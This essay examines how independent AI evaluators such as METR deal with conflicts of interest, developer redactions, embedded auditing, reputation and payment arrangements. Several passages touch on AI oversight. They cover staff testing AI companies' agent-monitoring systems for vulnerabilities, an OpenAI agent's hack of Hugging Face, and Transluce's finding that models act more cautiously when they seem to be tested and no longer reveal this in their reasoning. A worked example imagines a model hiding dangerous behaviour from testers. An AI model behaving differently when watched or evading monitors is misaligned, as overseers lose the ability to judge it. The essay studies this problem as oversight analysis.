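METR accepts free use of AI models and describes the amount as significant. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and tokens, which it uses for engineering and general research as well as evaluations. Other customers pay for tokens, so the free ones are gifts in kind. METR could probably buy some of them with donors' money instead, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model unless the developer agrees to sell it.

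METR has no fees to lose, so C in the leniency condition is zero if it includes only money. But METR still depends on developers' cooperation. In a progress report, METR (2025) said one of its core goals was to assess the whole industry regularly, in partnership with AI companies. If two or three of those companies refused to take part, METR would have little to assess, and its donors might question the value of funding it.

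Some of METR's donors also have financial ties to AI developers. Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, took part. Tallinn is the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which has donated to METR. A donor with shares in Anthropic could lose money if METR published a damaging report about the company. METR's published rule on donations covers developers' employees but doesn't mention their investors. But these donors have paid for a great deal of work on the dangers of AI, and nothing suggests that any of them has asked METR to soften a finding.

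METR has a written test for conflicts of interest among its staff. The team lists the details of every possible conflict and what each person contributed, then asks whether publishing all of this would give "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" materially less trust in the assessment. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. The test resembles the accountants' "reasonable and informed third party" test and has the same weakness, because the people with the conflict have to imagine what an outsider would think. It also covers only individuals' conflicts, so an analyst with no shares and no friends at Anthropic would pass easily while still knowing that METR needs Anthropic's cooperation next year.

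### Auditors by 31 December

Until 2026, developers mostly brought in outside evaluators because they chose to. On 29 September that year, leaders of six companies publicly promised to do so when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company sets up controls on its models, and an internal team checks them. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The accord creates no new legal duty, but Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

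Stan reports that the companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but don't have to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place until 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work before its client has decided what the controls should achieve. If the client asked for help drafting the standards, the auditor would later be judging its own work, which is the kind of conflict Desai warns about.

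The companies also aim for the board committee to meet by the end of January. That committee might protect an auditor from managers who disliked its findings, particularly if the committee also decided which auditors to hire and keep. Sarbanes-Oxley gave the boards of listed companies this power over their financial auditors.

European rules also create demand for outside evaluators. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test any model that might pose large-scale risks. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. It can also skip it if it started looking for evaluators early, for example through a public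 call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. The code increases the amount of outside evaluation, but developers still choose their evaluators. The code's second exception can also excuse a developer from outside evaluation when qualified evaluators are scarce.

### The auditors named so far

Anthropic named some of its evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026. It said it was working with METR, SecureBio (a non-profit that studies biological threats) and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early December, it was still unclear who would audit the other five signatories.

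Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that standard more clearly than the operational part. Accenture, with revenue of about $70 billion a year, doesn't depend on Anthropic to survive. But the two companies formed a joint business group in December 2025 to sell services based on Claude, Anthropic's model, and Accenture said about 30,000 of its staff would train to use it. A report that damaged Claude's reputation could hurt that business. As with Arthur Andersen and Enron, the firm's total revenue is a poor guide to its independence. It matters more whether the people who evaluate Anthropic, or the managers who set their pay, also gain from selling Claude.

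METR's terms are better known. Anthropic has given METR's team "employee-like access", and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. According to Akinai (2026), on the Japanese news site *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*, six people from METR received company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can redact some kinds of information from their risk analysis but can't veto its publication.

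Anthropic's managers still chose METR, though another part of the company could choose an evaluator instead. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and elect some of its directors, may request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

### What METR conceded to get four companies to take part

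In early 2026 METR persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part in a joint risk assessment. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR negotiate the agreements. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their secrets it could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on the industry. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

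METR was also unusually frank about what it had conceded. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could leave silently, for any reason, at any point before it had approved the use of its private information. The public knows that four companies finished, but wouldn't know if a fifth had read its private report and withdrawn. This gives a developer much the same power as confidential contracts gave Larkfield, since both let a developer see what an evaluator thinks before anyone else learns that the evaluation took place.

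The companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without notice to readers. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments.

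METR stands by its conclusions, but says that its work relies on strong working relationships with the companies and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It offered silent exit partly for this reason, and it objected to relatively few redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

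Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is normal editing, but METR doesn't say whether it held flattering claims to the same standard. If it didn't, the report would give readers a slightly rosier picture even if every sentence in it was true. The experiments on auditors and expert witnesses suggest that people in this position find it hard to notice such a bias in themselves, so METR's confidence in its conclusions doesn't show that it applied the same standard.

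This account is the best direct evidence that depending on developers for access influences AI evaluators. METR had no reason to invent it, since it makes METR look less independent. METR also had no fees at stake and plenty of money from donors. A small firm that needed both the access and the fee would presumably feel more pressure, and might be less willing to describe it.

### Secrecy and redaction

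METR also restricts what its staff say between reports. METR (2026) describes a confidentiality policy with six levels of secrecy, which covers its access to unreleased models, its relationships with developers and its funding. Researchers refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. They shouldn't confirm that METR lacks access to something, since that would also reveal information. They may discuss specific points about a developer using only public information, and the policy asks them to avoid sweeping comparisons except in official communications.

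Developers would be unwise to share secrets with an evaluator that didn't have rules like these. But the rules mean that outsiders can't infer much from METR's silence, because its staff might not be free to say that a company had refused METR access or withdrawn halfway through an assessment.

The companies' formal power over METR's reports has varied a lot, even within a single year:

| METR's work | What the company could do | What METR says happened |
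|---|---|---|
| Joint report on four companies, early 2026 | Leave silently or redact its private information, but not veto the public report | Companies removed some details, and METR flagged only those it thought highly relevant |
| Review of Anthropic's case on misalignment, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions and only minor changes |
| Assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact private information, while METR could disclose that it had done so | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

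The October review dealt with the risk that models might pursue aims their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text. They had agreed their terms before Anthropic announced the new arrangement with METR, and they expected different terms in future. Their statement is reassuring about the October review, but it could appear only because Anthropic, which could have vetoed the review, allowed publication.

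The November assessment was much larger. METR spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

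METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but not most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was removed.

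Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a description of a faster way to build AI would be valuable to competitors and might make the technology advance even faster. But a company hiding embarrassing evidence could give the same reason, and outsiders can't check the explanation against the redacted passages. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

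In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that readers shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). She accepts that readers will still have to trust evaluators not to lie. But if evaluators publish their evidence and methods, she argues, other scientists can tell which of them are competent and tough, and a developer will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. By that standard, the November assessment gave readers a better way to judge METR's honesty about the redactions than to judge its conclusions.

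The redactions in METR's report didn't necessarily make Anthropic look better. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR as implying that the full evidence for acceleration was stronger than what it could publish. He would have liked fewer redactions but thought they were acceptable if they made the report possible, and he urged Congress to obtain the full version.

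### Unwelcome findings that METR did publish

METR has publicly criticised the companies that give it access. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and said the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

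Anthropic planned to revise its report, so METR wrote a second review to match the planned changes. METR published both reviews and told readers to rely on the first, which judged the report as METR had originally received it. This kept the corrections from hiding the fault. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based this on later evidence, including its own tests. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's report to rely on.

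METR's November review of Anthropic's next risk report was more awkward for the company, because in effect it told the public that Anthropic had understated how fast its research was accelerating. In the version published in August, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than a factor of two. METR had also read the private version, where, as Brinsa describes it, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. From other numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

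METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by 15 July, the date the report covered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Cotra went further in her own name, writing that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, it looked as if the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by Mowshowitz).

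This is fairly strong evidence that an evaluator can depend on a developer for access and still contradict it. Only someone with the private report could have made the comparison, and METR published it three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access. METR also criticised a specific choice of words, which an evaluator worried about upsetting its client might have let pass.

But some findings would have been harder to publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned in September that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR was contradicting the wording of a report more than the views of the people in charge. Its reviews have also tended to criticise Anthropic's arguments while accepting its conclusions about overall risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*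 (2025) had already agreed with the company in October 2025. The risk may have been low each time. These cases therefore can't show what METR would do if it thought a model was too dangerous to release and the company disagreed.

### A small field with many connections

In September 2026, Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One example was METR's investigation of an OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

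Christiano wasn't on OpenAI's board while METR was investigating, which answers the simplest version of the objection. But an outsider can't tell from the order of events when he and OpenAI began to discuss the position, or whether the investigator knew. Those dates could matter under METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable person with all the details would trust the report less. The move from Anthropic to METR raises a different question, because a former employee knows where to look and which answers are evasive, but may also have friends at the company or own shares in it. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit and that former insiders are well suited to the work.

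In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects to the structure of the whole field. He examines the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum, which published proposed conditions for evaluators working inside companies. He describes wealthy people who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, charities that set up evaluators, and staff who move among the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of Guidelight, for example, had previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the AI companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures".

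His argument is about independence in appearance, and he says he isn't judging anyone's intentions. It's a good reason to disclose donors' investments and staff members' previous jobs. But a map of connections can't show whether an evaluator softened a report, and in a field this small almost any two organisations will have somebody in common.

The connections might also push evaluators in opposite directions. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing disasters caused by AI. Curi reports that critics object to METR's closeness to both this movement and the companies. An evaluator might exaggerate a danger to please donors worried about AI, or play it down to keep its access. There is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out.

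### Working inside the company

Amodei proposed a much closer relationship in September, in an essay calling on the industry to improve AI more slowly. To let outsiders verify a slowdown, he wanted evaluators to work inside the companies. At Anthropic, these evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. The company could redact information that was legally privileged, proprietary or sensitive for security, but it couldn't redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

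In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko asked two critics about the proposal to embed auditors in AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects embedded auditors to get a badge and a desk, go to Friday drinks and enjoy themselves. He says it then becomes difficult to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

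Neither critic mentions a bribe or a threat to a contract, and METR's refusal of fees would not prevent what they describe. The forensic experts in Murrie and colleagues' study met a lawyer for only 15 minutes, yet their scores favoured the side he said he worked for. An embedded evaluator may hear one company's view of the evidence every day for months.

Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents. He says an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. This makes his warning harder to act on, because evaluators learn which documents matter by talking to the engineers who wrote them, and those conversations are also how the two sides become friends. An evaluator who stayed away to remain impartial might not understand the system well enough to find its faults.

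Two short projects suggest that embedded evaluators can find faults. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In the other project, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, and also made several discoveries. METR published summaries of both projects. But a company that invites people to attack its monitoring wants them to succeed, so that it can fix the weaknesses before an AI exploits them. It may be less pleased with an evaluator who concludes that it should delay a release. Three weeks is also much shorter than the postings that worry Chiodo.

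Both critics doubt that the limits on redaction will hold. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The rule against removing unfavourable findings prevents the crudest abuse, but much of what an evaluator learns inside a company is proprietary in some sense, so an unfavourable fact will often qualify for redaction on another ground. Under the rule Amodei proposed, a company can do what Anthropic did in the November assessment, when it left METR's main conclusions in place but removed most of the best evidence for them.

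### Why a few cases can't give a rate

These cases do not show how often AI evaluators soften their findings or how often developers withhold them. The public sees a report only if a developer has agreed to an evaluation and has not used any power it has to block publication. The unpublished reports would matter most in estimating these rates, and very different rates of withholding can produce the same public record.

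Suppose developers commission 100 evaluations and 30 produce unwelcome results. The developers allow 60 of the 70 welcome reports to be published, but only 10 of the 30 unwelcome ones. The public then sees 70 reports, 10 of them critical, and misses two thirds of the unwelcome findings. It would see the same thing if developers had commissioned only 70 evaluations, 10 had produced unwelcome results, and every report had been published. Someone would need a list of all the evaluations that were started, including those a company quit without saying so, to tell the two cases apart.

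Softening is even harder to count, because it usually happens before there is a draft to compare with the final version. METR can say that it changed none of its conclusions during a company's review, but that wouldn't cover doubts its analysts talked themselves out of before writing the draft.

There are also too few published cases to show how often evaluators soften their reports. METR had released five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by early November 2026. Even if it softened none of them, evaluators in general could still be softening just under 45% of their reports, because at a 45% rate a random set of five would contain no softened report about one time in 20. These five are also far from a random set, since METR is an unusually well-funded non-profit and all five reviews cover one developer, which had invited it in. A commercial firm that a developer hires in the last week of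 December to meet a White House deadline will work under quite different conditions.

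## How far the evidence carries over to AI

Few AI evaluations are on record, so predictions about paid AI evaluators have to rest largely on evidence from other industries. The accuracy of those predictions depends on how closely conditions in those industries resemble conditions in AI evaluation.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine systems of oversight, including those for aircraft, nuclear plants' computer security, radio devices and company accounts. Governments tended to do more of the checking themselves where risks were uncertain, outsiders could get hurt, and checks were costly or involved sensitive information. Stein and colleagues conclude that companies should choose their own auditors only when the risks are well understood and the tests are standard. Many dangers of advanced AI are poorly understood and hard to test in a standard way.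 The study shows that having developers pay their evaluators is unusual for this kind of risk, but it doesn't show that the arrangement fails, because it describes how governments divide the work without measuring which arrangement catches more faults.

*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) compares AI auditors with the auditors and rating agencies of financial markets. Financial auditors and their clients both know what "going concern" means (a company that can stay in business), but AI auditors have no equally settled meaning for "fairness" or "explainability". Langenbucher mostly discusses laws on everyday uses of AI, such as credit scoring, but evaluators of advanced models have the same difficulty. Brundage and colleagues report that organisations differ considerably in what they count as a "dangerous capability".

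### Ratings, ships and AI models

The ratings column below describes mortgage securities before 2008, where the conflict of interest seems to have done the most harm. The rating agencies' clients in that market were few and large. In one sample of subprime mortgage deals, 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of the business, according to SEC figures that Bolton and colleagues cite.

| | Mortgage ratings | Ship classification | Advanced AI evaluation |
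|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | Few, very large | Many, mostly small | Very few, very large |
| Switching evaluator | Easy before the sale | Easy, but demands for repairs follow the ship between the main societies | Easy to drop one, harder to find another with the skills |
| When errors show | After years | Within months for visible faults, years for hidden steel | Within days for some faults in public models, perhaps never for rare dangers |
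| Can an outsider repeat the check? | Partly, if it can get the loan files | Yes, for what a port inspector can reach | Yes for many tests of public models, no for unreleased ones |
| Who bears the harm | Investors and the wider economy | Crews, cargo owners, insurers, coasts | Users and people who never used the model |
| Legal weight of a pass | High | High | Low so far |
| Evaluator's other income | Ratings of ordinary bonds | Fees from other ships | Donations, taxes, consulting or almost nothing |

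AI evaluation resembles mortgage ratings in the size of its clients. When the model is public, it also resembles ship classification in how easily others can check the result. Evidence from ship classification should therefore be a better guide to tests of public models, and evidence from mortgage ratings to tests of models that stay inside the company. This is an inference from the table, and no study of AI evaluators has tested it.

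### What an evaluator stands to lose

In the leniency condition, F + hC > qV, the left side is what an evaluator gains by pleasing a client, and the right side is its expected loss from having a false pass exposed. Osier, the imaginary evaluator, gets 40% of its income from Larkfield. If Osier's future income is 100 and a fail has a 50% chance of driving Larkfield away, an honest fail costs Osier 20 on average. Osier gets no bonus for a pass, so F is zero.

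Rowan, an imaginary non-profit, takes no fees and expects 100 from donors. But it needs Larkfield's permission to test new models, and an honest but unwelcome report has the same 50% chance of ending that permission. If Rowan lost permission but could still test other developers' models, its donors might give 10 less, so the report would cost it 5 on average. If the other developers also refused it access, donors might give 50 less, and the average cost would be 25. Rowan would then expect to lose more from an honest report than Osier does, even though no developer pays it.

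Suppose an evaluator gives a false pass to a public model. Outsiders have an 80% chance of running a similar test and, if they do, a 75% chance of finding the danger. If they find it, there is a 50% chance that readers blame the evaluator rather than some difference in the set-up. The chance that the false pass is exposed is therefore 30% (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5).

If the model never leaves the company, an evaluator that hid a danger may be exposed only after an accident. With a 5% chance of visible harm, a 40% chance that investigators trace it to the hidden danger, and a 50% chance that they can show the evaluator knew, the chance of exposure is 1%.

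| Chance of exposure | Osier (honesty costs 20) | Rowan, shut out by Larkfield only (5) | Rowan, shut out by every developer (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Leniency pays | Leniency pays | Leniency pays |
| 10% | Leniency pays | Honesty pays | Leniency pays |
| 30% | Honesty pays | Honesty pays | Honesty pays |

These figures are all invented, but varying them shows that the chance of exposure matters most. It differs thirtyfold between the two kinds of model, while each of the other figures plausibly varies much less. The chance that an honest report loses the client might be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the client's share of the evaluator's income from 10% to 40%, and the share of income that exposure destroys from 50% to 100%. Depending on where the three fall in these ranges, honesty breaks even at a chance of exposure between 1% and 40%. Honesty therefore at best breaks even when the chance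 of exposure is 1%, but is more profitable than leniency under most combinations when it is 30%.

The table assumes that an evaluator loses all its income if it is exposed. At a 30% chance of exposure, honesty is more profitable for Osier only if exposure would cost it at least two thirds of its income. It might lose less than that, because its other clients are also AI developers and some of them may not mind a lenient evaluator.

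Donors could also change Rowan's calculation, since some may give more after a report that confirms their fears about AI. If those gifts outweigh the loss of access, Rowan does better by reporting a real danger honestly, however small the chance that hiding it would be exposed. But it might also gain by exaggerating a small danger. Larkfield would at least have a strong motive to expose a false alarm, and the evidence to do so.

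A high chance of exposure doesn't guarantee honesty. Air crashes get thorough investigations, yet Boeing employees who certified its aircraft on the US regulator's behalf still felt pressure to go along with their managers. In surveys that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39% of them perceived undue pressure and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An analyst at an AI evaluator may likewise worry more about a manager's immediate reaction than about the firm's long-term reputation.

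### How the fee terms might matter

A developer can pay a fixed sum for several years of work, pay for one evaluation at a time, or buy evaluations together with consulting. Nobody has compared these terms among AI evaluators, so we can only infer their likely effects from the models and from other industries.

A long fixed contract should make an evaluator stricter at first. Suppose Osier expects six years of equal fees from Larkfield, totaling 40, and a contract guarantees the first three years. An early fail then puts only 20 at risk. Exposure would also cost Osier less, because it would keep the guaranteed fees. The chance of exposure needed to keep Osier honest therefore falls from 20% to 12.5%, then rises again as renewal approaches. If this is right, the same evaluator should write tougher reports early in a contract than late in one. The guarantee also gives it less reason to work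 hard, so a tougher report wouldn't necessarily be more careful.

If a developer pays for one evaluation at a time, most of the pressure on the evaluator comes from wanting to be hired again. For example, the fee for one evaluation might be 2 units, and the fees for all later ones might total 40. Banning bonuses for a pass should therefore help less in AI than it would have in mortgage ratings, where agencies usually earned their full fee only if they issued the rating.

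Selling consulting would put more of an evaluator's money at risk. If Larkfield pays a firm 2 for an evaluation and is about to buy 20 worth of consulting from it, the firm risks losing 22 by reporting a fail. Langenbucher warns that established firms have a reputation to protect but can face worse conflicts if they sell consulting to the companies they audit. New firms may have no consulting business, but they also have no reputation to lose. For them, she writes, "it might be rational to be a captured, rather than a strict auditor". If Larkfield were a new firm's only client, the firm would have to face a 50% chance of exposure before it preferred honesty.

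The prediction about consulting is less certain than the one about renewal, because studies found little sign that American auditors who earned more from services other than auditing were more lenient. However, those auditors had many more potential clients than an AI specialist has.

### Several evaluators and unsettled methods

Honest AI evaluators can disagree for many reasons. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that evaluators were using different scoring rules and different ideas of how a model might cause harm. Most had only a few weeks for a test, and some had days. Companies sometimes updated a model halfway through a test, or switched to a weaker version when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluator.

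Developers gain more from shopping for an evaluator when evaluators disagree more, and one decision about which runs to count roughly halved METR's estimate for GPT-5.4. Suppose the true figure for a model is ten hours and honest estimates of it have a standard deviation equal to a factor of two. The lowest of two independent estimates would typically be about 6.8 hours, and the lowest of three about 5.5. If better methods reduced the factor to 1.1, the lowest of three would be about 9.2. Under these assumptions, agreeing on methods would limit the damage from shopping more than cutting the number of evaluators from three to two.

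Developers can't easily commission three full evaluations of every model, though. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of advanced AI. Most shopping for a favourable evaluation will therefore probably happen before anyone signs a contract, as Larkfield's did. A developer can also run an evaluator's published tests itself and hire that evaluator only if the result looks good. Banks used the rating agencies' software in a similar way. A complete list of outside evaluations would not include these private trials.

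An AI developer can also retrain a model until it passes a test. Similarly, SEC staff noted in 2008 that the designers of mortgage securities could adjust a deal to get the rating they wanted more easily than other issuers could, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Staff Report On Credit Rating Agencies*. Retraining is useful if it removes the danger, but the pass means very little if the model has only learned the answers to that test. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often won't promise to keep evaluation data out of training.

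Some companies publicise a narrow test that they do well on. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed to be 100% accurate across all demographic groups, using a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The figure had no bearing on the main complaint, which was about how the company had collected its images of faces.

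### Reputation among a few developers

Reputation keeps an evaluator honest only if its mistakes are discovered while it still has income to lose. Companies replace AI models quickly, so there is less time to discover them. If a flaw has a 20% chance each year of causing visible harm, a product used for five years has a 67% chance of causing it, while a model replaced after six months has an 11% chance. The next model may have the same flaw, but a different evaluator may have approved it, and each evaluator could then blame the other.

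Even when the harm is clear, people may disagree about what the evaluator should have noticed. Langenbucher describes PIP, a French company that made breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had assessed the company for the safety mark it needed to sell the implants in Europe. A patient argued that checking PIP's delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. Germany's highest civil court held that TÜV had done its duty and could rely on the documents PIP gave it. French courts concluded the opposite. An AI evaluator that missed a danger in a new kind of system would probably have more excuses than TÜV, because there would be no settled standard to judge it by.

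An evaluator that expects $50 million of future income can lose at most that amount of it, whether the danger it hid does $100 million of damage or $100 billion. The prospect of a bigger disaster therefore gives it more reason to be honest only if bigger disasters are more likely to expose it.

In Mathis and colleagues' model, reputation keeps a rating agency honest only when a large enough part of its income comes from something other than complex products. Applied to AI, this suggests that reputation least restrains a small commercial firm that evaluates only advanced models. A large accounting or consulting firm has more income at stake, but only if its other customers would leave after a scandal. Most of Arthur Andersen's customers stayed until prosecutors charged the firm. Donations may be a better safeguard, because someone who gives money for honest testing has little reason to keep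 supporting an evaluator that hid a danger.

Sivan Frenkel's *Repeated interaction and rating inflation* may be the closest match to the AI market. It models rating agencies that have one reputation among investors and another among clients. There are even fewer leading AI developers than there were large issuers of mortgage securities. These developers can learn which evaluators give way in an argument, while the public sees only the final report. METR's published criticism of Anthropic shows that evaluators don't have to give way, but METR doesn't depend on fees for its income.

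### Public models and reported incidents

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can test it without asking to see any files. Raji and colleagues describe how this access helped in facial recognition. For years the US standards agency, NIST, regularly tested these systems without measuring how their accuracy differed between demographic groups, so it missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. An outside audit called Gender Shades finally drew attention to the gap.

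By analogy, evaluators of public AI models should be more careful because any competent outsider might contradict them. But the outsider needs to test the same version of the model, or the evaluator can blame different results on an update. Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that looks for unannounced changes by comparing a model's "fingerprints" over time.

More incidents are also becoming public. Companies now routinely report that criminals or governments have misused their models, and METR investigated an OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face. Each report lets outsiders compare what happened with what an evaluator had concluded. If the developer has kept the model and its logs, investigators can also run the model again, which nobody could do with the Prestige. But Brundage and colleagues warn that bad publicity gives companies a reason to hide incidents, so disclosure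 may not keep improving.

Some developers might prefer a strict evaluator. Langenbucher lists several reasons to hire one voluntarily, including reassuring investors and customers, satisfying insurers and preparing for lawsuits over faulty products. If these groups can tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one, strictness could win evaluators business, as it did for S&P among American insurance companies. But if an insurer or a court accepts any certificate, developers have a reason to look for the easiest one to get, as issuers did when regulators gave all AAA ratings the same legal weight.

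### Unreleased models and models that react to the tester

Outsiders can't retest a model that only the company's staff use, and Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators usually couldn't see how companies were using AI internally. Such a model can still do harm, for instance if someone steals it. Investors in mortgage securities at least found out that a security was bad when the payments stopped. If AI evaluators soften their findings, they will probably do so most for unreleased models, so their record on public models may make the field look more reliable than it is.

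Repeating a test also works best when the thing under test doesn't react to the tester. Soot from a boiler in Gujarat was the same whoever measured it, but AI models can react to who seems to be testing them. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported an experiment that gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking, as Krywko describes. The effects were small on average, but when the person seemed to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. Older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their written reasoning. Newer ones no longer did, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

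If a model behaves well for every tester but badly in actual use, two honest evaluators will reach the same wrong conclusion. The second opinion then adds false confidence, as a second AAA rating did for mortgage securities.

This could also protect a dishonest evaluator. Suppose Osier sees a dangerous behaviour in Larkfield's private logs and leaves it out of its report. Outsiders test the public version, but the model hides the behaviour in nine out of ten cases where they would otherwise have found it. Their chance of finding it falls from 75% to 7.5%, and the chance of exposure falls from 30% to 3%. Osier now does better by being lenient, and even Rowan does if only Larkfield would shut it out. The small effects Transluce found don't show that any current model hides this much, so the example shows how public retesting could fail, not how well it works today.

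Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, thinks evaluators need to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is testing it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that sampling people's ordinary conversations with a model "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Before a model is released, its only ordinary use is by the developer's own staff, so an evaluator would again need the developer's permission to sample that use.

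## Changing who pays and who chooses the evaluator

Developers could pay evaluators through a common fund, or insurers, governments, donors or users could pay instead. Each of these payers has its own interests, and most would still need the developer to give the evaluator access to the model. If someone else paid Osier's fee, for example, Larkfield would still own the model that Osier needs to test.

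### A common fund that assigns evaluators

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed an AI Assessment Fund. Each large developer would pay in a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%. An independent non-profit, advised by the industry and civil society, would run the fund, decide which evaluators were qualified, select them and pay them. Leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion at the time, so at that rate each would have owed between about $10 million and $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare these amounts to what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

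Suppose Larkfield and three competitors together spend $100 billion a year on general-purpose AI, and Larkfield accounts for $40 billion of it. The levy raises $50 million, including $20 million from Larkfield. The fund spends $5 million on its own staff. The four developers each release two models a year, and each model needs five evaluations, for a total of 40. The fund pays $1 million for each evaluation, whatever the result. It spends the last $5 million on back-checks, picking five evaluations at random for a second firm to repeat.

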